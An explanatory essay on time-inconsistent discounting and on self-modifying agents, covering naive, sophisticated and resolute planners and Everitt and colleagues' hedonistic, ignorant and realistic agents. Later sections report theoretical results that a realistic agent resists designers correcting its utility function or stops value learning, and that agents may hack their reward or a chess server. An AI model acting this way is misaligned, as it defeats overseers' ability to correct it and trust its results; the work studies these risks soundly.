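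## Modelling an agent whose valuations shift with time

Unlike the absent-minded driver, who wants the same thing at every junction, many agents change their preferences over time because they give a reward more weight as it comes closer. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies utility at delay $d$ by $1/(1 + kd)$. If $k = 1$ and delays are in days, someone choosing between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 values the first at $100/31 \approx 3.23$ and the second at $110/32 \approx 3.44$, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they value the 100 dollars at 100 and the 110 dollars at 55, so they take the 100. They value the two equally when the smaller payment is nine days away, and prefer the smaller one after that.

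Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the relative weights it gives to future dates don't change as time passes. If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition, with no discounting as the case γ = 1. An agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed date, and about none after it, also keeps to its plans. An agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead may not, because each time it moves, its horizon then includes a new step.

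### The delay recursion

To describe an agent whose valuations shift, Evans and colleagues add the delay to both equations:

$$C(a; s, d) \propto e^{\alpha \, EU_{s,d}[a]}$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1 + kd}\, U(s, a) + \mathbb{E}_{s', a'}\big[EU_{s',\, d+1}[a']\big], \qquad s' \sim T(s, a)$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps between the agent's present and the state it is thinking about. It is 0 whenever the agent acts, and it rises by one with each step that the calculation looks ahead. The second equation doesn't yet specify where the later action $a'$ comes from, and this is where two types of agent differ:

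$$\text{naive: } a' \sim C(s', d+1) \qquad\qquad \text{sophisticated: } a' \sim C(s', 0)$$

The naive agent assumes that its later self will value outcomes as it values them now, from a distance. But when it reaches $s'$, that state is its present, so it sets $d$ to 0 and chooses from $C(s', 0)$. The sophisticated agent also uses $C(s', 0)$ for its forecast, so it predicts its own choices correctly. In the program, the two agents differ only in one argument, which is `delay + 1` for the naive agent and `0` for the sophisticated agent.

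The sophisticated agent still discounts. It predicts its later choice using a delay of 0, but values the result of that choice using a delay of $d + 1$, because the result is still that far away. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the same point about a similar agent, which knows its bias but still favours its present self.

At $k = 0$, every delay has the same weight, so $C(s', d + 1)$ and $C(s', 0)$ are the same function. The delay then drops out of both equations, and the naive and sophisticated agents both become the undiscounted agent of the original definition.

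A naive agent with softmax noise underestimates how reliably it will make easy choices, and it would do so even with exponential discounting. Suppose that $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that a choice between utilities of 10 and 0 lies one step ahead. The agent halves both utilities, so it forecasts that it will pick the 10 with probability 0.92. When it reaches the choice, it counts them in full and picks the 10 with probability 0.99. A perfect maximiser doesn't make this error, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best.

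### Two routes to a café

The following example uses $k$ = 1 and agents that maximise without noise. A short route passes a donut shop after two steps and reaches a café after three. A long route avoids the donut shop and reaches the café after four steps. The donut is worth 5.5 and the café meal 10, or 9.9 by the long route because of the extra walking. The agent counts each value on arrival and can't turn back.

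| Outcome | Utility | Value at the start | Value at the donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 5.5 | 5.5/3 = 1.83 | 5.5 |
| Café by the short route | 10 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Café by the long route | 9.9 | 9.9/5 = 1.98 | no longer possible |

At the start, every agent most prefers to reach the café by the short route. The naive agent assumes that it will still prefer this at the donut shop, so it sets out by the short route. At the shop, it values the donut at 5.5 and the café at 5, so it eats the donut. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would eat the donut if it took the short route. It therefore values that route at 1.83 and takes the long route, which it values at 1.98. The resolute agent takes the short route, walks past the donut shop as planned, and eats at the café. Without discounting, the naive agent gets 5.5, the sophisticated agent 9.9 and the resolute agent 10.

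The effect of the self-model depends on $k$. Below about 0.82, neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent is tempted at the shop, and both take the short route to the café. Between 0.82 and 2, they behave differently, as described. Above 2, the sophisticated agent discounts so steeply that it prefers a donut after two steps to the café after four, so it takes the short route knowing that it will stop for the donut.

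Evans and colleagues set their version on a grid of streets with a second donut shop, slightly nearer to the start. They point out that if no long route were available, a sophisticated agent that expected to give in would go straight to the nearer shop. If it valued the café enough, it would correctly predict that it could resist. Foresight helps the agent avoid tempting states, but if it can't avoid them, it chooses as inconsistently as the naive agent.

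A noisy sophisticated agent may knowingly take the short route despite the risk of giving in to the donuts. At α = 1, it would walk past them with probability 0.38, which makes the short route worth 2.09 to it, more than the long one. It ranks the long route first only when α is above about 2.5, where it would give in more reliably.

### Consistent planning

The sophisticated agent follows advice that Strotz gave in the 1950s. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) summarises the advice: the agent should expect its later selves to disobey, and should choose its best present action given that. Strotz called this consistent planning. The agent rules out every plan it won't carry out and picks the best of the rest, which is also what an actualist would recommend. In the example, this rules out the café by the short route and leaves the long route and the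 donut.

Consistent planning and naive planning can lead to the same behavior. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) credits Robert Pollak with solving Strotz's saving problem in 1968 for both types of agent, when utility is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose a saver has 12 units to spend over three years, and gives full weight to the present year and half weight to each later one. The naive saver spends 6 and plans to spend 3 in each of the remaining years, but in the second year spends 4 and leaves 2 for the third. The sophisticated saver foresees this split and still spends 6 in the first year. With logarithmic utility, a bad division of the savings lowers later utility by the same amount however much there is to divide, so foreseeing the bad division gives the saver no reason to save more or less.

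### Keeping to the plan

In the café example, consistent planning leaves the agent 0.1 worse off, because it takes the longer route to avoid a choice it would otherwise make later. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can do better by being resolute. He rejected the assumption that an agent partway through a plan must judge the rest of it as though it had arrived there without one.

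His case rests on the resolute agent doing better than the sophisticated one by the standards of both its earlier self and its later self, whose weakness caused the problem. At the start, the café is worth 2.50 by the resolute agent's short route and 1.98 by the sophisticated agent's long one. After two steps, the resolute agent is one step from the café and values the meal at 5, while the sophisticated agent is still two steps away and values it at 3.3.

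The usual objection is that by the time the agent reaches the donut shop, the long route is gone, and its remaining options are worth 5 and 5.5. Being resolute has already brought it there by the short route, and eating the donut won't undo that. If it walks on while preferring the donut, it acts against its own preference and gains nothing by it. If it walks on because it now prefers to keep to its plan, its valuations haven't shifted as the problem assumed. McClennen allowed that adopting a plan can change what an agent later prefers, but critics can answer that this describes a different agent and doesn't tell the original one what to do.

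The delay recursion makes the second half of the objection precise. To model a resolute agent, a modeller can keep the naive agent's equations but let $d$ continue counting from the moment the agent made its plan instead of resetting it to 0. At the donut shop $d$ is 2, so the agent compares 1.83 with 2.50 and walks on. Its forecast, the same as the naive agent's, is now correct. But its weights are tied to dates, and by Lattimore and Hutter's result an agent with such weights never changes its plans, so the modeller has removed the shifting valuations.

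Resolution is still possible, since people sometimes keep to plans they no longer feel like following. An agent's self-model has to be right about whether the agent can do this, because an agent that wrongly believes itself resolute is naive. The plan's starting date also needs a defence, because an agent that first made a plan at the donut shop would resolve to eat a donut.

### When an accurate forecast costs utility

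An agent that can't be resolute is not always better off being sophisticated, though the café example suggests it is. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows this using a simpler discount than the hyperbola, called present bias, which gives full weight to the present and the same reduced weight, β, to every later step. In the paper's example, β is one half. Someone has a coupon for one film, and over the next four Saturdays the cinema is showing films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

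| Saturday | Film now | Naive agent's alternative | Sophisticated agent's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13/2 = 6.5, so waits | 5/2 = 2.5, so goes |
| 2 | 5 | 13/2 = 6.5, so waits | 8/2 = 4, so would go |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5, so goes | 13/2 = 6.5, so would go |
| 4 | 13 | | |

The naive agent always expects to wait for the best film, but it gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows it would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second it would have no reason to wait for the 13 and would take the 5. It therefore takes the 3 on the first. An agent without present bias, or a resolute one, gets 13.

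The sophisticated agent does worse than the naive one even when the first self discounts later utility. On the first Saturday, the agent values a film worth 8 in two weeks at 4, so the sophisticated agent's first self would prefer the naive agent's result to its own. It can't have that result because its later selves are sophisticated too. If they were naive, the first self would correctly foresee the 8, value it at 4 and wait. An accurate forecast can't hurt the self that makes it as long as the other selves behave the same. The harm comes from the other selves' forecasts, which change what those selves do.

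The agent can also become sophisticated one round of reasoning at a time. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) describes an agent that works out what it would do under its naive strategy, chooses its best response, and repeats the process. After a finite number of rounds, it arrives at the sophisticated strategy. With the four films, the agent gets 8 under the naive strategy. After the first round, it knows it would give in on the third Saturday, so it goes on the second and gets 5. After the second round, it goes at once and gets 3.

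A small bias can cause a large loss in this way. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that a reward worth 1 this week grows by 10 per cent a week for a year, reaching about 142 in week 53. In every week before the last, the sophisticated agent expects that if it waits, it will take the reward the next week, which it values at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the present one. It therefore takes the 1 now. The naive agent waits until week 52 and gets about 129. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the sophisticated agent's reasoning with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players who know which round is last don't cooperate even in the first. A little uncertainty can restore cooperation there, and they suspect that it might help here too, but they warn that the analogy is imperfect because each self acts only once and so can't build a reputation.

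Foresight helps when the agent has to do an unpleasant task instead of receiving a reward. In a companion example, the agent must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The naive agent puts it off until the last Saturday and misses the film worth 13. The sophisticated agent knows that it wouldn't write the report on the third Saturday, so it writes it on the second and misses the film worth 5. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that the sophisticated agent always acts at least as early as the naive one in problems of this kind. Acting earlier helps an agent that would otherwise delay a chore, but it hurts an agent that should wait for something better.

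This rule holds only for activities that the agent does once. Suppose three weekly films are worth 6, 11 and 21. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent gets 6 and the naive agent gets 11. With two coupons, the sophisticated agent gets 32 and the naive agent gets 17. The sophisticated agent sees that if it uses a coupon this week, it will use the other next week and miss the best film. If it skips this week, it will have a coupon for each of the remaining films. The naive agent uses a coupon this week because it thinks it will save the other for the best film.

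Both types can also make choices that no agent with constant valuations would make. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated agent can do something in the first week for no reward at a cost of 1, in the second for a reward of 5 and a later cost of 8, or in the third for a reward of 1 at no cost. With β at one half, it acts in the first week. Acting in the third would be better, but the agent knows that if it waited, it would act in the second. In another example, a naive agent passes up a reward of 1 at no cost because it expects to do something better the following week, fails to do it, and ends up with a cost of 1 and no reward.

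### Partial naivety

Most people presumably fall between the two extremes. Sarver's lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) describe an agent that knows it will be biased but underestimates how much. Its true weight for later utility is β, but it believes its later selves will use a larger weight, β̂. The agent would be sophisticated if β̂ = β and fully naive if β̂ = 1. In the report example, where β = 1/2, its behavior depends on β̂ as follows.

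| Believed weight β̂ | Writes the report on | Film missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Saturday 2 | 5 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | Saturday 1 | 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Saturday 4 | 13 |

Better self-knowledge does not always improve the agent's result. In the narrow middle band, the agent wrongly believes that if it waits, it will write the report on the third Saturday. That prospect is unpleasant enough that it writes the report at once, and its mistake leads it to do better than the sophisticated agent. Above 0.625, an agent that knows about some of its bias does no better than one that knows about none. The café example has a similar threshold. An agent whose true $k$ is 1, but that expects to discount with a $k$ of 0.8 at the donut shop, believes it will resist and then eats the donut, as the fully naive agent does.

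Sarver proves that in any particular problem, an agent that is close enough to sophisticated behaves exactly like a sophisticated one, but how close it must be depends on the problem. Suppose that β is 0.5, β̂ is 0.51, and the disutility of a compulsory task starts at 1 and grows by 98 per cent at each step. The agent slightly prefers doing the task at the next step to doing it now, because half of 1.98 is 0.99. It also believes that its next self would do the task, since 0.51 × 1.98 is slightly more than 1. So it waits, and reasons the same way at the next step. By the eleventh step, the disutility is over 900. A fully sophisticated agent does the task at the first or second step, when the disutility is at most 1.98.

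### Later selves as players in a game

Lattimore and Hutter model a sophisticated agent and its later selves as a game with one player per time step. Each player chooses the action for its own step and wants to maximise the whole stream of rewards, weighted in its own way.

In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and hand over to the second player. The second player then chooses between taking 3 now and waiting, which gives 1 now and 3 at the next step. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values the three possible reward streams at 8, 5 and 9. It would prefer to hand over if the second player would then wait. But the second player gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1, so it values taking the 3 at 9 and waiting at 6. Since the second player won't wait, the first player should take the 4. A naive first player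 would hand over, hoping for 9, and get 5.

The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player, at any point in the game, could do better by changing its own action. If the game has a last step, backward induction finds one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists in endless problems if the weights each player gives to all future steps have a finite sum. Their proof doesn't cover the earlier problem, in which stopping at step $n$ yields $1 - 1/n$ and an undiscounted maximiser has no accurate self-model, because the weights there add up to infinity.

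However, an equilibrium may not be unique. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that looks only at the current step and the next one, and can stop at step $n$ for a reward of $n/(n+1)$. The naive version always sees a better reward one step ahead, so it never stops and gets nothing. The sophisticated version has two equilibria, one in which it would stop at every odd step and one in which it would stop at every even step. In both, the agent predicts its later choices correctly. It stops when the next stop after this one is two steps away, beyond its view, and waits when it expects to stop at the next step for more. The first equilibrium gives it 1/2 and the second 2/3. The player at step 1 would prefer the second, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that later players will follow it.

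Sarver gives a warning that applies here. If a sophisticated agent relies on one equilibrium at odd steps and the other at even steps, it always expects to act at the next step, so it procrastinates for ever. Each forecast describes a valid equilibrium, but the agent has to use the same one throughout. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, proved that several equilibria also exist in a model of economic growth where a government weighs the welfare of successive generations. The players in that model are the generations, so the later selves are different people.

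Lattimore and Hutter call the equilibrium policy "arguably rational" for an agent that knows exactly how its weights will change, but they doubt that the agent should always follow it. They also show that such an agent isn't an ordinary maximiser, because in some problems no single set of weights would reproduce its behavior. They prefer to avoid the difficulty by building agents with consistent discounting. That is sensible advice for a designer, but it's less useful for modelling a person, because the modeller can't choose how the person discounts.

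A naive agent's loss from small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, is bounded. Measured by the first player's weights, the loss can't exceed the sum of the changes in the agent's weights from step to step, plus an arbitrarily small amount for the distant future. But the sum has a term for every step, so a slight inconsistency that recurs over a long problem can still cause a large loss.

### How common is naivety?

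O'Donoghue and Rabin saw signs of both sophistication and naivety in everyday life. People join Christmas savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics, which would make no sense if they expected to behave well anyway. People also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Economists usually assume sophistication because it is closer to their standard assumption that people forecast correctly. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned them to check which of their results come from present bias and which from foresight about it.

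In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) measured naivety in individuals. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, he found the κ that made each participant indifferent between this arrangement and a lottery that paid the prize with probability κ, whether or not they logged in. This probability measures how often the participant expected to remember. By comparing it with how often each participant logged in, he classed 56 per cent as naive, 29 per cent as sophisticated and 15 per cent as too pessimistic. Most participants were partly aware of their forgetfulness, so partial naivety describes them better than complete naivety.

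Ten days give only a rough measure of how often someone remembers, but bad luck alone would not easily explain why the optimists outnumber the pessimists by almost four to one. The larger limitation is that forgetting a website is different from giving in to a donut. Le Yaouanq argues that a test of self-prediction can use any source of error, but acknowledges that self-control needs separate study. The percentages therefore show that many people overestimate how well they will carry out a plan, but a modeller shouldn't use them as the shares of naive and sophisticated agents in problems of temptation.

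Hyperbolic discounting may also not reflect shifting valuations at all. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found almost the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex. They attribute the pattern to the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth. If they are right, the recursion with $1/(1 + kd)$ may still predict what people choose, but someone who plans to wait for 110 dollars and then takes the 100 may have miscalculated rather than changed what they want.

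## Accounting for actions that change the agent's later choices

In the café example, the agent's valuations shift by themselves as time passes. An agent's actions can also change its later choices. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. To value such an action, the agent has to count the action's effects on both the world and the choices that follow.

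The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will protect their goals from change, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the later system still pursues it. Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it computes expected utility.

### A two-step game

*Universal agents and utility functions* (Heinisch, 2012) examines agents whose utility function may change between steps. A commenter on the post proposed a small game in which the agent chooses A or B twice, and its utility depends on the pair of choices. Between the two choices, an outside program swaps the utilities of AA and AB in the agent's memory.

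| Choices | Original utility | Utility after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that assumes its utilities won't change expects to follow A with another A, so it values A at 10 and B at 1, and plays A. By the second step it has the new utilities, which favour AB, so it plays B. By the original utilities, AB is worth −1, the lowest value in the game.

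An agent that predicts the swap sees that it will play B at the second step whatever it does at the first. A is then worth −1 and B is worth 1, so it plays B and gets 1.

An agent that judges its choices by the utilities it will have at the end also plays A, correctly expecting AB and valuing it at 10. It makes the same moves as the agent that foresaw nothing, so it also ends with −1 by the original utilities.

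### Three value functions

These agents differ in the utility function they use to value the future and the choice function they use to forecast it. Everitt and colleagues express these differences as three recursions.

In their model, every action has two parts. One part, $\check a$, affects the world, and the other installs the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use from the next step on. In a second version of the model, the agent installs a new utility function $u'$, and its later self then chooses optimally by that function. An agent that doesn't want to change simply reinstalls what it has. It can make almost any change at any step, which overstates what a real agent could do. (The one restriction is logical. If a policy's output could be any policy at all, there would be more policies than there are policies, so the agent can install only those that have names, such as computer programs.)

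A modification to the agent matters only if it changes what the agent later does or how it values the results, because neither the utility function nor the environment depends on the modification itself.

Write $h$ for the history so far, $e$ for the next observation and $\pi$ for the policy that the agent is evaluating. The value of an action $a$ is then one of the following:

$$
\begin{aligned}
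\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(hae) + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma\, V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ picks after $h$. The utility function $u$ is the agent's current one, and it stays the same at every step of the recursion. The hedonistic recursion instead uses the utility function the agent will have at each step. The realistic recursion differs from the ignorant one only in the policy in the superscript of the last $V$. The ignorant agent predicts its later choices using the policy it is evaluating, even after an action that would replace that policy. The realistic agent uses the replacement.

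| Agent | Utility function that values the future | Policy that chooses in it | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | later | present or later | seeks it | cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | present | present | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | present | later | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

The ignorant agent resembles the naive one from the café example, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated one. "Ignorant" describes the formula the agent uses, so an agent could have a detailed and accurate account of how its actions alter its own code and still compute ignorant values.

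Two of the three appear in Heinisch's post. Her Agent 1 is the ignorant one, because it acts as if its present goals will last, and her Agent 2 is hedonistic, because it maximises the utility it will experience at each step. She preferred Agent 2 and invited readers to look for flaws. One flaw is that Agent 2 accepts Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's Simpleton Gambit whenever its immediate loss is smaller than the later gain. The gambit offers an agent maximal utility for ever if it becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. A commenter then described a fourth agent, the realistic one, which refuses the gambit because the simpleton would do nothing to advance the agent's current utility function.

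### What each agent does with the opportunity

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each agent. They illustrate the theorems with a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its moves are legal and who has won. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens.

A hedonistic agent enters the command (Theorem 14). Each step is worth at most 1, so no policy can have a value above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and installing a constant utility of 1 achieves this maximum. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play good chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old utility function. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly forecasts its later policy, so better foresight would not stop the chess program from entering the command.

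An ignorant agent is indifferent to which successor policy it installs (Theorem 15). If two policies differ only in the successor they install at one step, the agent assigns them the same value, because it evaluates both as if it will keep following the original policy, and neither the observations nor the utilities depend on what it installed. It therefore has no preference about whether to enter the command, and no reason to avoid installing a policy that ruins its play.

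A realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal by realistic values makes only harmless changes to it (Theorem 16). Every policy it later installs does as well by the original utility function as the initial one would have done, in every situation that actually arises. The proof moves forward one time step at a time. Suppose the agent is choosing optimally now but installs a successor that would choose worse than the initial policy after some possible observation. It could have taken the same action in the world and installed the initial policy instead, which would have brought the same utility now, no less after any other observation, and more after that one. Since that observation has positive probability, the agent's choice wasn't optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

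(The full proof also has to rule out that past modifications affect the best attainable value. They don't, because some optimal policy never modifies itself.)

We can compare the three attitudes in the two-step game by letting the agent choose whether the swap happens. The realistic agent plays A, refuses the swap, plays A again and gets 10. It would give up as much as 9 in utility to refuse, since it can secure only 1 if the swap goes ahead. The ignorant agent values A at 10 with or without the swap, so it is indifferent to the swap and may end with 10 or −1. The hedonistic agent is also indifferent, because AA is worth 10 by the old utilities and AB is worth 10 by the new ones. But it would accept a utility function that gave 100 to every outcome.

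Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, since their value function is the measure of performance. The theorem adds that their choices remain as good after any number of modifications. It also allows useful changes, such as a faster program that makes equally good choices, and the utility function needs no penalty for self-modification.

The restriction to situations that actually arise is necessary because an agent that has played A can still install a policy with an absurd entry for histories that begin with B. Those histories can no longer occur, so the entry makes no difference, although it would if the agent misremembered its first move.

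Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, that an agent with realistic values never modifies itself if it discounts at a constant rate, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. He defended the last condition by asking why an agent would go to the effort of a change that gained it nothing. But the result depends heavily on that condition. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an ignorant agent with the same rule would never modify itself either, because it sees every choice about modifying itself as a tie. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties, so it covers every optimal policy, while Hibbard showed only that one optimal policy avoids self-modification.

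The condition on discounting also matters. The sophisticated agent in the café example would welcome a change that made it walk past the donut shop, because at the start it prefers doing that to taking the long route.

An agent that never changes itself can still learn. A policy in these models maps whole histories to actions, so an agent that behaves differently after more experience is still following the same policy. Hibbard adds that an agent can't judge a better method of prediction by looking ahead with its existing one. It has to learn from what has already happened, using a rule that is already part of its definition.

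### A finite life without discounting

Everitt and colleagues assume a discount factor between 0 and 1. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, remark that the results don't depend on this assumption, because one can rescale the utilities. The rescaling is easy when the agent's life has a known last step.

Suppose that the agent lives for $n$ steps and weighs them equally. Multiply its utility at step $t$ by $\gamma^{n-t}$, and give every step after the last a utility of 0. The discount multiplies utility at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so each step now counts for

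$$\gamma^{t-1} \times \gamma^{n-t} = \gamma^{n-1}$$

times its original utility. The factor is the same for every step and doesn't affect which policy is best. The rescaled utilities still lie between 0 and 1, so Theorem 16 applies to the undiscounted agent exactly as it stands. The other two theorems carry over directly. A hedonistic agent can give itself a total of $n$, which is the most that any policy could achieve, and the ignorant agent's ties remain ties when $\gamma$ is 1.

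At its last choice, the realistic agent becomes indifferent to what it installs, because no successor's choices will affect its utility. If the machine keeps running after the steps its utility function covers, the theorem guarantees nothing about what it becomes.

The rescaling needs a value for $n$, so it doesn't work for an endless undiscounted life. In that case, there may be no optimal policy to start from, or the recursion may have false solutions, as in the problem where every agent leaves the button for its successor.

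### Correcting a wrong utility function

By Theorem 16, a realistic agent protects its original utility function whether or not it is the right one, so it has a reason to stop its designers from fixing a mistake in that function.

The realistic agent may not even need to interfere with a correction to spoil it. Suppose that the program in the two-step game belongs to the designers, who make the swap because AB should have been worth 10 from the start. The realistic agent foresees the correction and plays B, after which the designers can get at most 1 by their corrected utilities. An ignorant agent plays A, receives the correction and then plays B, which gives them the full 10. Foresight protected the agent from a harmful change earlier, but here it spoils a helpful one, and the agent cannot tell from the payoffs which kind of change it is facing.

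Everitt and colleagues give two related cases. If designers let an agent's utility function change as it learns what they value, the realistic agent will prefer to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current utility function. Designers may also make an agent try actions that look inferior, in case its beliefs about the world are wrong. Trying these actions usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the part of itself that makes it try them.

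The theorem also covers only the agent's own policy and utility function. The chess program would not set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chess server to report a win after every move.

### Agents that fall slightly short of the best

Tětek and colleagues asked what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent is not a perfect maximiser. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best attainable. If an agent meets this standard at the start and can modify itself, its expected shortfall over the future, as measured from step $t$, can be as large as

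$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A loss of δ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent evaluates plans at the start. The agent accepts any plan that looks no more than ε worse than the best, so δ can grow with $t$ as fast as discounting shrinks it, up to the largest possible loss.

With γ = 0.99, the best possible total is 100. An agent with ε = 0.1 starts within 0.1 of that, but its shortfall may grow to 0.27 by step 100, about 2 by step 300, about 15 by step 500, and the whole 100 by step 689. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is nearly exact, using an example in which one action is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and each policy in a long chain installs the next. With these values of γ and ε, the chain can take the good action for 688 steps and the worthless one forever after. Measured from the start, the loss is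 just under 0.1.

Self-modification only partly explains this decline. A fixed policy could also act well for 688 steps and badly afterwards, and it would pass the same test at the start. The paper's contrast with an agent that can't modify itself assumes that this agent also stays within ε of the best at every later step. That is reasonable if a sound decision procedure runs afresh at each step. Self-modification is dangerous because the agent can replace that procedure with one that lacks this assurance, for a loss that looks negligible in advance.

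Discounting is the other cause of the exponential growth, which disappears when γ = 1. Tětek and colleagues leave the finite undiscounted case to later work, but their argument implies that the expected shortfall in that case cannot exceed ε, because a loss of δ at any step counts for δ at the start. The agent can still concentrate its errors. For example, if it lives for 1,000 steps worth up to 1 each and ε is 10, it may gain nothing in the last ten steps.

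The bound also holds only on average over what the agent may observe. With the discounted numbers above, an agent could install a policy that loses everything after an observation that has probability 0.001, because 0.001 × 99 is less than 0.1. When ε is 0, the same reasoning recovers Theorem 16, though Tětek and colleagues claim only that it holds with probability 1 and say that the original statement has counterexamples. The two statements are equivalent if every observation has positive probability, a condition that both papers include in their definitions.

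Wrong knowledge has different effects from imperfect choice. A perfect maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too steep a discount has no reason to install a policy it considers worse. Its worst-case loss is therefore the same with or without self-modification, and doesn't grow over time. But the loss isn't necessarily small. With γ = 0.99, utilities that are off by up to 0.001 at each step can lower the total by 0.2. For probabilities that are off by the same amount, the bound on the loss is about 18 out of 100, though the true worst case may be as little as half that.

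These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. The agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

For the softmax agent of the 2016 definition, the number of possible modifications matters as well as how harmful each one is. The agent is very unlikely to choose any particular harmful modification, but a program can go wrong in a great many ways. Suppose that staying as it is has a utility of 10 and every harmful modification has a utility of 0. At α = 1, the agent picks a harmful modification 4 per cent of the time if a thousand are available, and 82 per cent of the time if a hundred thousand are.

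A theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* concerns a leader who must choose a successor without knowing which of several situations the successor will face. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would act as the leader would, the leader's choice leads to the same results as appointing that candidate. Among leaders whose choices depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, those who meet this condition in every case are exactly the expected utility maximisers. Such a leader never mixes options that lead to different results, whereas a softmax agent with finite α does so all the time. The softmax agent's choice of successor is as noisy as its other choices, so the successor may be more or less noisy than the agent itself.

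### Trusting a successor

The realistic agent is assumed to know what every possible successor would do, which is a demanding assumption, especially if the successor thinks faster or knows more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent can leave its later self alone without predicting its choices in detail. The paper says that an agent trusts its successor if it doesn't prefer to modify that successor when given the opportunity. Earlier work had agents prove that their successors were reliable, and ran into the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, so *Understanding Trust* uses expected utility instead of proof.

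Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observation. A standard example is a game in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars. An agent that decides by what it then knows will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it already pays on heads.

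In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, as long as the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it, and in a fair world the two have the same utility. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

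In the other version, the agent chooses one entry of its policy at a time while uncertain about the rest, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and one of each pays nothing. If it expects its other self to press green with probability $q$, pressing green is worth $10q$ and pressing red is worth $5(1 - q)$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is below a third. It would do better to press green and force its later self to do the same.

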